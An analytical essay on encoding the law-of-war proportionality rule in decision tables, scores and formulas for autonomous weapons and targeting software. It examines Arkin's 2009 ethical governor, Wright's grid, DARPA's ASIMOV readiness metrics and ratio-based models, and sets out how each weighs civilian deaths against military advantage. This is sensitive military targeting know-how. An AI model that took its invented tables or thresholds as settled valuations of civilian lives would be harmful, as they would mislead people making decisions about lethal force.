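# Scoring military advantage against civilian harm in weapons decision tables, and who should set the values

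## The proportionality rule and what a decision table must contain

Under the law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, an attack on a military target can be lawful even if it kills civilians. The proportionality rule forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Commanders apply this rule by judgement, but a machine can apply it only if somebody has already turned that judgement into scores, bands or limits. One way to do that is with a decision table, a grid that gives a verdict for each combination of scores.

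Take a tank parked beside a house where a family of four is sheltering, and suppose the attacking army has adopted this (invented) table:

| Expected civilian harm | Low military advantage | Medium military advantage | High military advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Refer to higher command | Permitted | Permitted |
| Medium | Forbidden | Refer to higher command | Permitted |
| High | Forbidden | Forbidden | Refer to higher command |

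To find the right cell, a machine needs an estimate of how many of the four will probably die or be injured, and how much of the house will collapse, if this missile hits this tank at this hour. It also needs a score for how much destroying the tank will help the attacker, the boundaries between the bands, and a verdict for each of the nine cells. Sensor data can help estimate the harm but can't determine where "medium" harm ends.

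### The wording of the rule

The main treaty text is Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. It prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental "loss of civilian life, injury to civilians ...", or a combination of these, if the harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers call this incidental harm, and soldiers usually call it collateral damage. Rule 14 of the Red Cross study of customary law has practically the same wording. According to *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), state practice makes the rule binding custom in both wars between states and civil wars. That matters because some military powers, including the United States and Israel, are not parties to the Protocol.

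The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, is narrower than the ordinary rule. It makes a disproportionate attack a war crime in international conflicts only if the attacker launches it intentionally, knowing that the harm would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" advantage. An engineer who copied this criminal standard into a table would permit some attacks that the ordinary rule forbids. Gillard (2018), in a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, warns against reading the Statute's limits into the ordinary rule. About twenty military, academic and government experts took the same view at a 2016 meeting in Quebec, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) organised with Université Laval. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Gisel's account of that meeting, records the experts'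 personal opinions, not the ICRC's legal position.

Scholars disagree about how far the harm must outweigh the military advantage before it counts as excessive. Gillard finds no indication that the imbalance has to be significant. Zając (2023), a philosopher who writes about the ethics of autonomous weapons but starts from the legal wording, cites scholars who hold that it does, and that close cases break no law. He also cites Adil Haque's stricter ethical view that soldiers should hold back from any attack that isn't clearly proportionate. This dispute affects the three diagonal cells in the table above, which could say "permitted" on the permissive reading and should probably say "forbidden" on Haque's.

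### Three judgements inside one verdict

Following an earlier analysis by Amoroso, Zając divides the proportionality test into three parts: estimating the harm, assessing the advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. He argues that different people can do them, and that software can do the first.

Collateral damage estimation means predicting the incidental harm from using a given weapon on a given target at a given time. For example, it might predict whether a 2,000-pound bomb aimed at a bridge would bring down the apartment block next to it. The estimate depends on blast, fragments, building materials and statistics about who is likely to be inside. The Quebec experts described a sophisticated process, used by technologically advanced militaries, that accounts for the munition, the place, the time of day and how crowded the area is. Zając calls such work physics rather than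 ethics, and he notes that even sceptics of autonomous weapons accept that machines can do the basic version.

But someone has to choose which consequences belong in the estimate before the software runs, because that choice is not a question of physics. Suppose the missile also cuts the power to a water-treatment plant, and people fall ill weeks later. Gillard would count the illness if the attack caused it and the attacker could reasonably have foreseen it, however many steps lie between them. The experts who wrote a manual on air and missile warfare could not agree on this point. A table based only on blast deaths will put some attacks on infrastructure in too low a band.

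The second part, military advantage, depends on what the commander is trying to do. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol recognises only ground gained and enemy forces destroyed or weakened, not political benefits or damage to civilian morale. Within those limits, the value of a target can vary widely. Zając gives the example of a single tank that blocks a road. Destroying the tank matters a great deal if the commander has chosen that road as a main route for a major offensive, and much less if the commander has chosen another road. In the table above, choosing the blocked road could move the strike from "refer" to "permitted", even though the danger to the family in the house stays the same.

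An analyst also cannot always score one strike on its own. Gillard gives the example of the diversionary attacks around the Pas de Calais in 1944, which drew German attention away from Normandy and had military value only as part of the landing. She insists that the attacker measure advantage and harm over the same scope, so if the advantage is that of the whole operation, the harm must be too. A table that counted each strike's contribution to winning the campaign, but only the civilian deaths at the place it hit, would always favour the attacker.

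A commander can still misjudge the advantage, for example by clinging to a useless position or overrating an obsolete enemy vehicle, and Zając argues that such mistakes can make an attack disproportionate. The advantage also depends on the chance of success, so a missile that will probably miss the tank offers less than one that will probably hit it.

The third part is difficult in a different way, because military advantage and civilian harm are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common unit. Gillard takes two easy cases from military manuals. Bombing a lone fuel tanker deep inside a crowded city would be excessive, while hitting an ammunition depot with a farmer at work in the next field would not. People struggle to judge cases between these extremes. One expert in Quebec described a strike expected to kill Al-Baghdadi, then leader of the Islamic State group, and two junior commanders,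 along with around 15 civilians. It would also destroy the house they were in and damage a nearby school. The expert saw no clear answer to whether the harm would be excessive.

Measuring both sides in a common unit would not settle the calculation either. Another participant pointed out that when an attack is meant to prevent an unlawful attack on civilians, both sides of the comparison consist of civilian lives. Gisel records that the question of how to balance those lives against each other remained. That is a value judgement, which more accurate data about the house would not settle.

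### Estimates, valuations and bands

It is easy to confuse estimating how many of the family will die with deciding how much those deaths count against the tank. Investigators can check the estimate after the strike by counting the dead, and the Quebec discussion included the point that armies ought to revise their expectations when earlier attacks have turned out differently from the forecast. No comparable check could show that the value assigned to those deaths was wrong.

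Calculating expected civilian deaths already involves a value judgment. One missile might be certain to kill one member of a family of four, while another has a one-in-four chance of killing all four and otherwise harms nobody. Each has an expected toll of one death, so software that multiplies deaths by probability treats the two attacks as equally bad. Gillard says that less likely harm should carry less weight, which supports discounting in general but does not show that these two attacks are equally bad.

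The table also needs values for property. Nearly all the Quebec experts who addressed the question held that every civilian life has equal weight in law, though one suggested an exception for medical staff. They valued objects by their usefulness to civilians, ranking a school above a shop, and apartments that house six families above the same apartments with two. They disagreed on whether property damage could ever outweigh a single life. Gillard adds that homes should count for more than business premises, because people who lose their homes are displaced, and that damage to a water-treatment plant counts for more where earlier attacks have damaged others. The same physical damage can therefore need different scores in different towns.

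Most tables avoid exact valuations by using bands. J. D. Wright proposed in 2012 that commanders class both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial, which gives nine combinations. Substantial advantage with marginal harm is clearly proportionate, and the reverse is clearly excessive. Where the two bands match, Wright treats the attack as proportionate but advises against it in counterinsurgency. Zając thinks this improves on the bare legal text, but he objects that it only moves the vagueness from "excessive" to "moderate". He makes the same objection to the larger grid that the roboticist Ronald Arkin published in 2009.

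A second problem is that bands only rank harm. "High" harm is worse than "medium" harm, but the labels don't show by how much, whereas ten deaths are twice as many as five. Gisel reports that armed forces have for many years used some grids with words and others with figures. Replacing the words with figures can hide the problem, but it does not by itself turn a ranking into a measurement.

When a programmer chooses numbers to stand for low, medium and high, that choice can change which attacks are forbidden, and so make a value judgment that nobody has discussed. Suppose the programmer codes the bands as 1, 2 and 3, divides harm by advantage, and forbids any attack that scores above 1.75. High harm for medium advantage scores 1.5 and passes, while medium harm for low advantage scores 2 and fails. If the programmer instead codes the bands as 1, 10 and 100, their order stays the same, but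 both attacks score 10 and fail.

A table that groups harm into bands also needs cut-offs between them. If "medium" runs from three deaths to ten, three deaths get the same score as ten, but eleven get a higher one. Zając remarks that we would think it a mark of insanity to claim that making seven families homeless to save one life is acceptable but making eight homeless is not. An army can defend such cut-offs as administrative, which is roughly how it treats a casualty limit, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or is barred. It would be much harder to defend them as truths about what lives are worth.

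### Judging before the attack

The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that the decision to attack is judged by what the attacker knew, or could reasonably have found out, when making it. If four more people were hiding in the cellar and no reasonable search would have revealed them, their deaths do not make the decision unlawful. Likewise, an attacker who expected excessive harm cannot use the missile's failure to explode as a defence.

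The test for this judgement, known as the reasonable commander standard, is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal used an early form of it in the Galić case of 2003, asking what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected. An official review of NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia had already proposed the "reasonable military commander" as the standard. It accepted that commanders might differ in close cases, but expected many to agree when the harm was clearly disproportionate.

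It is unclear how much the standard settles. In Quebec one participant called it inherently subjective, and another replied that the law must aim at objective criteria. Gisel also records a mention of empirical research in which people with military expertise reacted in radically different ways to similar scenarios. Fixed bands in a decision table would make verdicts more consistent between commanders, but if reasonable commanders disagree about the middle cells, the table's designer cannot fill them just by asking what a reasonable commander would do.

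The Protocol also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. A pilot who arrives to find far more civilians than the planners expected has to reconsider the attack. Because a score may be worthless within hours, a table needs fresh inputs and a rule for stopping when they change.

### What the table leaves out

An attack marked "permitted" in a proportionality table may still be unlawful. The ICRC's online casebook lists separate requirements: the weapon, tactics and target must be lawful, the incidental harm must not be excessive, and the attacker must take all feasible precautions.

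The first step is to check whether the target is a military objective. Under the definition in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, an object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. A tank in use by the enemy easily meets this definition, but the house does not, and no score for advantage can make it a target while it remains just a house.

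The attacker also has a duty to minimise harm to civilians. Suppose the crew will probably drive the tank into an open field at dawn, and the attacker would lose little by waiting. Then the attacker should wait, even if the table permits a strike tonight. Gisel notes that American planners apparently take precautions first and assess proportionality at the end, while some European forces assess it early and then repeatedly. Some of the experts feared that the American sequence could lead planners to assume that an attack is proportionate merely because they have taken every feasible precaution.

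In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers describe a hypothetical targeting system with separate tests for choosing between targets of similar military value, assessing proportionality and minimising harm. All three tests use the same two variables, military advantage and incidental harm, so an error in either one affects the whole system. Kwik and colleagues show where the numbers would go, but do not claim that anyone could build each module in practice.

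### Weapons that act and software that advises

Kwik and colleagues point out that different machines need different parts of this scheme. A decision aid might need only target sorting and collateral damage estimation, while a smart missile might run only the proportionality test.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, explain that its users may not know the exact target, place or time of the attack. Any scores must therefore be set before activation. States disagree on whether scores set in advance can ever be enough. Some regard this as a technical problem that can be solved where the setting is simple and predictable. Others hold that deciding what is "excessive" requires human judgement that no formula can replace, and that the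 user must make the whole assessment before the attack.

Recent reports from the battlefield concern decision-support systems, which recommend or assess targets while a person takes the decision. In June 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) described such systems as reportedly already in use to nominate and prioritise targets, and cited reports of military decision support from Gaza and from the war between Russia and Ukraine. It mentioned better estimates of collateral damage only as something commentators have suggested. Reports that software helps to pick targets are therefore not evidence that software weighs civilian lives against military advantage.

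Some weapons can also fire on their own, and a single machine can work either way. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages the selected target independently. A support system can also become autonomous in practice without any change to its hardware. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement, can reduce the operator to passive approval. An operator who approves every "permitted" result gives the family beside the tank little more protection than the table alone.

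## Ronald Arkin's table for an armed drone, 2009

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology filled in every cell of a decision table and let a simulated drone act on it. The table comes from Arkin, Ulam and Duncan's technical report *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009), which the US Army Research Office paid for. Their "ethical governor" is software that checks each proposed lethal action and blocks those that break its rules. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within safe limits.

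The drone existed only in simulation. The designers made its controller try to attack every enemy it recognised so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

### The order of the tests

The governor starts with prohibitions, which come from the law of war or from the rules of engagement, the orders on when and how a military may use force. Each prohibition is a short logical formula. The one for cultural property, for instance, applies if the drone has identified its target and the target is near a cultural landmark. If any prohibition applies, the governor stops the attack, however valuable the target.

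If nothing prohibits the attack, the governor checks for an obligation to carry it out, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without an obligation, the drone does not fire, even if the attack is legal.

The software checks proportionality last. It picks the weapon most likely to destroy the target and searches for a place to release it. It gives each release position a score for what Arkin and colleagues call "carnage", based on damage to buildings and numbers of casualties, and keeps the position with the lowest score. If that score is too high for a target of this importance, the software switches to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon has an acceptable score, the drone does not attack.

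In one demonstration, enemy soldiers have gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where the drone has permission to attack. The governor treats the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocks the attack at the first test, without assessing proportionality.

People keep some control over the rules. Changing the stored law of war requires special "two-key" permission, the rules of engagement change from mission to mission, and an operator can override individual constraints. But the whole system depends on the drone being able to tell soldiers from civilians and measure how sure it is. Arkin and colleagues called this a major assumption of their research, though they believed engineers would eventually manage it.

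### The table and the weapon figures

This is the table the software uses to decide whether the carnage is too high:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
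| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The table uses "military necessity" to mean the target's priority, which takes the place of military advantage in the legal rule. Levels 3 and 4 have identical verdicts. Every cell gives a final answer instead of sending difficult cases to a higher commander. At level 5 the table permits high damage, and because "high" has no upper end, the table sets no limit on how many civilians may die for a top-priority target, though the separate prohibitions would still apply.

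Arkin and colleagues say these values are purely hypothetical. They needed numbers to run the demonstration, and it would be unfair to read the table as their view of what a convoy is worth in civilian lives.

The weapon figures are hypothetical too. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles they are:

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the target | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to non-combatants | Radius of damage to structures |
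|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb (500 lb) | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

In each row the radius for non-combatants is twice the radius for combatants, which makes the casualty estimate somewhat more cautious. The report gives no reason for choosing that factor.

### The convoy, the hospital and the taxi

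In the main demonstration, the drone carries four Hellfires and two GBU-12 bombs. It finds an enemy convoy. A regional hospital is a short distance to the west, a heavily populated apartment building is to the north and a stationary taxi is to the south. The military necessity is 2, so the table allows no more than low collateral damage. Nothing prohibits an attack on the convoy itself, and the rules of engagement require one. The software then checks proportionality, starting with the GBU-12.

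A prohibition protects the hospital. The governor rejects any release position that would put the hospital inside the bomb's radius of structural damage, at any level of necessity. This is arguably stricter than the legal text the designers encoded, which prohibits ever making a hospital the object of attack, because the object of attack here is the convoy.

The people in the apartment building have weaker protection. No prohibition covers their home, and only the level 2 row protects it from the bomb. If somebody had entered the convoy as level 5, the table would have allowed the bomb to damage the building, provided the search found nothing less harmful.

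The software finds no position for the GBU-12 that spares everyone. It chooses one that leaves both buildings undamaged but may kill the occupants of the taxi. This counts as "low" damage, so the drone is allowed to drop the bomb. Arkin and colleagues do not say how many people are in the taxi.

The taxi's occupants might have survived if the software had searched in a different order. Once the GBU-12 has an acceptable release position, the published algorithm returns that position and stops. It never checks whether a Hellfire, which harms non-combatants only within 20 feet, would spare the taxi. A Hellfire is also much less likely to stop the convoy, but the drone carries four, and if each has an independent 20% chance, firing all four would succeed about 59% of the time. A proportionality test should consider whether sparing the taxi's occupants justifies reducing the chance of stopping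 the convoy from 90% to 59%. The software skips this comparison because the cell for level 2 and low damage already permits the attack. At level 1 it would have had to reject the GBU-12 and try the Hellfire, assuming that the order to attack still stood.

That is hard to reconcile with the attacker's duty to minimise civilian harm and with the report's own ethics. Arkin and colleagues say the governor follows the philosopher Michael Walzer's Principle of Double Intention, which requires attackers to try to reduce civilian deaths and to make some sacrifice to do so.

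A building 600 feet from the explosion would escape structural damage but would be well inside the 2,000-foot circle in which non-combatants may be harmed. The report doesn't give distances for the hospital or the apartments, or explain how the software counts people who are indoors.

### Values that someone still has to supply

To use the table, the software must rate estimated casualties as "low", "medium" or "high", but the report gives no cut-offs. In the convoy example, the people in one taxi count as low and damage to a crowded apartment building counts as more than low, but the example doesn't show how to rate a minibus carrying twelve passengers.

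The report also doesn't explain how a building compares with a life. The carnage score combines structural damage with casualties on all sides, including enemy soldiers, whose deaths don't count as civilian harm in the legal comparison. Arkin and colleagues describe the calculation as utilitarian, meaning that it adds up the harms, but they publish no weights. Because the algorithm has to rank release positions by a single score, the code must contain some weight that determines whether a position that would destroy an empty school ranks above one that would kill a pedestrian.

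Somebody also has to choose the necessity level. In the demonstrations the designers assigned level 2 to the whole mission area because they knew of no high-priority targets there. The governor's main loop runs only after someone has authorised lethal force and assumed responsibility, so they clearly expected a person to be involved beforehand. But they don't say whether that person, a planning staff or the software would score the convoy. They called their values hypothetical, which left the real ones to others, as engineers in this field usually do.

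### Wright's nine cells and the problem of vagueness

Wright (2012), in *‘Excessive’ ambiguity*, approached the same problem as a military lawyer. In April 2007, shortly before the US Army sent him to Iraq as a legal adviser, he asked a panel of specialists whether there was any consensus on what "excessive" meant. He got answers ranging from harm that would "shock the conscience" to harm that was just plain "unreasonable". The grid he later proposed looks like this:

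| Military advantage | Marginal expected harm | Moderate expected harm | Substantial expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Proportionate (refrain in counterinsurgency) | Excessive | Clearly excessive |
| Moderate | Proportionate | Proportionate (refrain in counterinsurgency) | Excessive |
| Substantial | Clearly proportionate | Proportionate | Proportionate? (refrain in counterinsurgency) |

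Wright relies on commanders to choose the bands in good faith and with common sense. He advises restraint in counterinsurgency because killing civilians can turn the population towards the insurgents.

Wright himself put the question mark in the last cell. According to the Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I, incidental losses should never be extensive, whatever the military gain. A group of experts on air and missile warfare held that a large enough advantage could justify extensive losses. Wright thinks such doubts should be resolved in favour of civilians. Arkin's table permits the attack in the corresponding cell.

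The legal scholar Gary Solis, whom Zając quotes, holds that no matrix or formula resolves the dilemma of proportionality. Wright's own example gives some support to a narrower objection, that bands only replace "excessive" with other vague words. In the example, thirty-five enemy soldiers with a tank and four light armoured vehicles are blocking a bridge in a city, next to a three-storey apartment building holding 36 to 72 people. An air strike would probably kill or seriously wound between four and nine of the people inside. A commander who can't tell whether nine casualties would be excessive will hardly find it easier to say whether they are "substantial", and Wright does not place the case in his own grid.

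Even without numbers, the grid helps officers find the source of a disagreement, which the word "excessive" alone does not. Two officers who agree on the bands must also agree on the verdict. If their verdicts differ, they can check whether they disagree about the danger to the apartments or the importance of the bridge.

In a footnote, Wright suggests that armed forces could put numbers on the bands, for example 0–1 expected civilian casualties for marginal harm, 2–4 for moderate and 5 or more for substantial. These figures make "moderate" precise but arbitrary, since he gives no reason for drawing the line between four and five.

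The bridge shows another problem with cut-offs. The forecast of four to nine casualties falls partly in the moderate band and partly in the substantial one. If the strike offers a moderate advantage, it is proportionate at four casualties but excessive at five. An army would need another rule on whether to use the low end of the forecast, the middle or the worst case, and that choice would affect how well the residents are protected.

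Wright expects military advantage to vary with the circumstances and the objectives, and so gives no numbers for it, even in the footnote. The vagueness objection is serious here. If three people are in the taxi beside Arkin's convoy, the expected harm is moderate on Wright's figures, and the strike is excessive if destroying the convoy brings a marginal advantage but proportionate if the advantage is moderate. Arkin and colleagues call the necessity "relatively low" when they introduce the mission and "moderate" when they come to the convoy, although the level is 2 throughout. That slip doesn't affect their own table, but in Wright's grid it would decide whether the drone may kill three people. Formulas that divide harm by advantage have the same problem, because they also need a number for the advantage.

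### From a verdict to a readiness score

Arkin returned to the convoy example in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2025 workshop paper written with Alan Wagner of Penn State University and two co-authors from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The paper uses the same hospital, apartment building and taxi for a readiness score. The score is meant to help commanders and test organisations judge beforehand whether an autonomous weapon is fit for a certain kind of mission, whereas the 2009 governor decides whether a drone may fire at a given moment.

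The weapon gets a score on each of the Pentagon's five principles for artificial intelligence, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. On the responsibility principle, for example, 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the minimum legal standard, as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers stand for percentage improvements over that minimum. Letters can mark ethical abilities beyond what the law requires: A for double intention, B for honour, C for assurance about the justice of the war itself, and D for help with hard choices, such as whether to fire on a child soldier whom the law allows a soldier to shoot in self-defence.

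The developers work out a score by starting with the claim that the weapon acts ethically and breaking it into smaller claims until they can check each one against data. They combine the ethical difficulty of the mission, the weapon's specified capabilities and its behaviour in many simulated variants of the mission. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe an early version of this system but give neither a formula for the final score nor a score for the convoy.

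It's unclear what a 2 would mean, because the paper doesn't say whether a percentage improvement would be measured in civilian deaths, mistaken identifications or something else. Where 1 falls on the scale depends on the lawyer, who would have to decide whether killing the people in the taxi is acceptable before anyone could score a drone that kills them. Filling in the old table's cell for level 2 and low damage requires the same judgement.

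The paper also defines proportionality as using no more force than the military objective needs, which is not the legal test. The smallest bomb that would destroy the convoy passes the paper's test even if it kills everyone in the apartment building. The letter A also rewards reducing civilian harm as something beyond the law, but the law already requires attackers to take all feasible precautions. Walzer's principle may demand more than that, but a scorer would need to know where the legal duty ends.

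### ASIMOV and its first results

Arkin's later work had funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and quotes the aims of a DARPA programme called ASIMOV. DARPA published the call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), on 25 January 2024. That December, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. They are to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to perform it. The programme does not build weapons. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said at the time that nobody knew whether its goal was possible.

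Adherence to the commander's intent is a key part of what the programme measures. A weapon could therefore do well on that part by faithfully applying a commander's bad valuation of civilian lives, and the benchmark would miss the problem unless another part tested for it.

ASIMOV was probably near its end in October 2026. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes a two-phase, 24-month programme, which would finish around the end of 2026 if it started when it was announced in December 2024. The programme page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, lists aims but no results or end date. The Defense Department was updating its rules on lethal AI weapons in the summer of 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon*.

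Two papers give some idea of what the contractors have produced, although neither names ASIMOV. One comes from the University of New South Wales, which received an ASIMOV contract (ASU News, *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, 2025). In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) wanted software to run huge numbers of simulated battles without needing a person to weigh the ethical considerations in each one. They calculated each consideration's weight from how much its scores varied, reasoning that a factor that hardly varies does little to separate the options. They accept that if casualties are high in every scenario, casualties should get less weight. That may be a sensible way to pick informative tests, but it's a strange way to value lives, because deaths are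 no less bad when every option causes them.

The researchers' worked example compares two sets of scenarios for an autonomous weapon. The first averages 15 for "force protection", a stand-in for military advantage, and 4 for "proportionality", where a higher score makes an attack more acceptable. The second averages 8 and 10. With weights of 0.54 and 0.46, taken from the simulation data alone, the first set scores higher, 9.94 to 8.92. When the researchers add a human expert's expectations, the weights become 0.07 and 0.93, and the second set scores higher, 9.86 to 4.77.

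Akay and colleagues take this reversal as a reason to include human judgement. But their method gives the most weight to whichever factor differs most from what the expert expected. The expert had not said that proportionality mattered thirteen times as much as force protection. They do assume that a decision-maker has already approved the underlying scores and built their importance into them, which leaves the hardest part of the valuation outside the calculation.

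The other paper, *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026), has authors from Kitware and several other organisations and acknowledges DARPA funding. It tests a simulated drone that searches for military targets such as a mobile radar. It rates the difficulty of each task from 0 to 100, using factors such as rain, fog and altitude, and gives the drone credit for the difficulty of the tasks it completes. A separate "confidence" figure is the share of tasks the drone passed.

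Failing a task can raise the readiness score. In an illustration by Diller and colleagues, a system passes three tasks with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and scores 30, the lowest of the three. On the next run it fails the easiest task, which drops out of the calculation, so the score rises to 50 while confidence falls to about 67%. The average over both runs is a score of 40 with 83% confidence. They chose this method to keep successes and failures separate, but a commander who looked only at the score would be misled.

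Diller and colleagues' drone was good at recognising enemies, civilians and other objects, and it usually completed its mission. It did badly at holding back from marking targets near bystanders, even in the easy scenarios. That test checks only whether the drone avoids civilians, without asking it to judge how many civilians a radar might be worth. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilian bystanders are likely to be present.

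## Formulas that score civilian harm as a ratio, a cost or a limit

A designer who wants to avoid bands can use a formula, which takes one number for military advantage and another for incidental harm. It can divide one by the other, charge a cost for each death, or set a limit on deaths. These methods can give different verdicts on the same attack. To see how, take two invented strikes:

| Strike | Military advantage | Expected civilian deaths | Deaths per point of advantage |
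|---|---|---|---|
| A, on a supply truck | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| B, on a command post | 40 | 6 | 0.15 |

The deaths come from collateral damage estimation. The points for advantage come from whoever scores the targets.

### The ratio test

Kwik and colleagues published the formulas for their hypothetical targeting system in 2022. The same three researchers developed it further the next year (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*). For proportionality, they divide the incidental harm by the military advantage, and call the attack legal if the result is no higher than a threshold, p:

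incidental harm ÷ military advantage ≤ p

If p is 0.18, strike B passes and strike A fails, although A would kill a third as many people. The harm the test allows rises in proportion to advantage, with no upper limit. A strike expected to kill 600 civilians would pass if somebody scored its advantage at 4,000. The formula does not reflect the Red Cross commentary's view that losses should never be extensive.

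Neither paper gives p a value. Kwik and colleagues leave political and ethical requirements out of the model because every state and military organisation has its own policies, and say they rely on legal requirements, which are universal. But no treaty sets a value for p, so one army could set it at 0.05 and another at 0.5, and both could claim their software follows the law.

The 2023 article replaces incidental harm with a "civilians" score that falls as harm rises, and prints the test as military advantage ≤ p × civilians score. Read literally, this test would reject some attacks because their military advantage is too high. This is probably a mistake, because the article still describes p as the ratio that separates excessive attacks from the rest. An engineer would do better to start from the 2022 version.

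### Choosing between attacks

The model has two more tests that use the same scores. One comes from Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, which requires an attacker choosing between targets of similar advantage to take the one that endangers civilians least. In 2022 the formula required the two advantages to be approximately equal but didn't define "approximately". In 2023 it required them to be exactly equal, so the rule would not apply to scores of 40 and 39.9. Somebody has to decide how large a difference to allow, and allowing a larger one protects more civilians.

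The other test covers the duty to minimise harm and selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Kwik and colleagues explain this duty as a choice of weapons and methods, such as a less destructive warhead or a different time of attack. However, their formula compares "decisions", each of which combines a target, a weapon and a method of delivery, so it also compares attacks on different targets.

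This can leave the commander with no acceptable attack. Suppose there is a third invented strike, C, on an isolated lookout post, with an advantage of 2 and 0.1 expected deaths. Its ratio is 0.05, the lowest of the three, so B now fails the minimisation test. If the commander also requires an advantage of at least 10, which the model allows, C fails too. Zurek and colleagues' system accepts only attacks that pass every test, and it compares each attack with the full list of options, so it would reject all three, even though B meets both the proportionality threshold and the commander's requirement. The designers could avoid this by removing attacks that don't meet the commander's requirement before they compare ratios, or by comparing only different ways of hitting the same target.

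The system's last step is to rank the remaining attacks by military advantage. There will rarely be more than one left to rank, because only attacks that tie for the lowest ratio reach this step.

Even for a single target, the option with the lowest ratio may not have the fewest expected deaths. Suppose the attacker could hit the command post in strike B with a smaller bomb, for an advantage of 30 and 5 expected deaths. The ratio would be about 0.17, so an attacker following the rule would use the larger bomb, with one more expected death. This may be defensible, since Kwik and colleagues point out that commanders may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage. But the formula fixes the trade-off, so giving up a quarter of the advantage is acceptable only if it reduces expected deaths by more than a quarter.

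### What goes into the scores

Zurek and colleagues build both scores from narrower ones, which they call values. The "civilians" score covers the life, health, well-being, possessions and infrastructure of civilians. Military advantage includes ground gained and disruption of the enemy's activities. They take the list of values, and a method for combining them, from *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), a working paper that Zurek wrote with the legal researcher Taylor Woodcock and two others. Before calculating a ratio, someone has to decide how much a damaged water main counts against a broken leg, and how much a captured hill counts against a delayed enemy convoy.

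The software then predicts the possible results of an attack, scores each one, multiplies each score by the result's probability and adds up the products. It leaves out any result whose probability is below a threshold, which is supposed to mark a reasonable chance of happening. This could leave many deaths out of the total. If the threshold were 2%, the software would ignore a 1% chance of bringing down a building with 200 people inside, which amounts to two expected deaths, the same number as in strike A.

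There are two ways to score the results of an attack. A programmer can write a formula based on the weapon and the numbers of soldiers, civilians and buildings, which Zurek and colleagues say is how current systems work. Alternatively, human annotators can score many example results, and a machine-learning program can learn to predict the scores for new ones. Zurek and colleagues suggest collecting the annotators' scores with something like an existing online tool for democratic deliberation. An annotator who scores a ruined clinic at 7 and a ruined school at 5 has made a value judgement, and the program will apply that judgement in every later attack.

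Zurek and colleagues say all commanders would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten. They are less sure how far, if at all, a farmer's death is less grave than a health worker's, or whether destroying a museum and its art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. They say equally reasonable commanders might disagree about attacking either building if the enemy's high command were meeting there. They offer no weights for these cases. The farmer and the health worker count equally under the view that most of the Quebec experts took.

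Zurek and colleagues don't expect commanders to supply the weights either. A commander who bombed the hotel probably couldn't say how much each extra staff officer killed or waiter injured had counted. They suggest that researchers might infer the weights from many past cases, but they also describe people's preferences as partial orderings, meaning that someone may rank some pairs of outcomes but not others. A commander may have no view on whether the museum is worse than the hotel. Once each building has a number, the software will always rank one above the other or treat them as equal, which adds preferences the commander never had.

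They accept that human commanders don't put advantage or harm into figures when they decide, but say that an autonomous system needs a representation it can quantify and formally compare. This is a reasonable description of what their own system needs, but it doesn't show that the numbers measure anything. A machine can also use bands, as Arkin's simulated drone did. A computer does need a definite rule for every case it will meet. Dividing deaths by advantage is one such rule, but it needs much more precise scores than a table with a few bands does.

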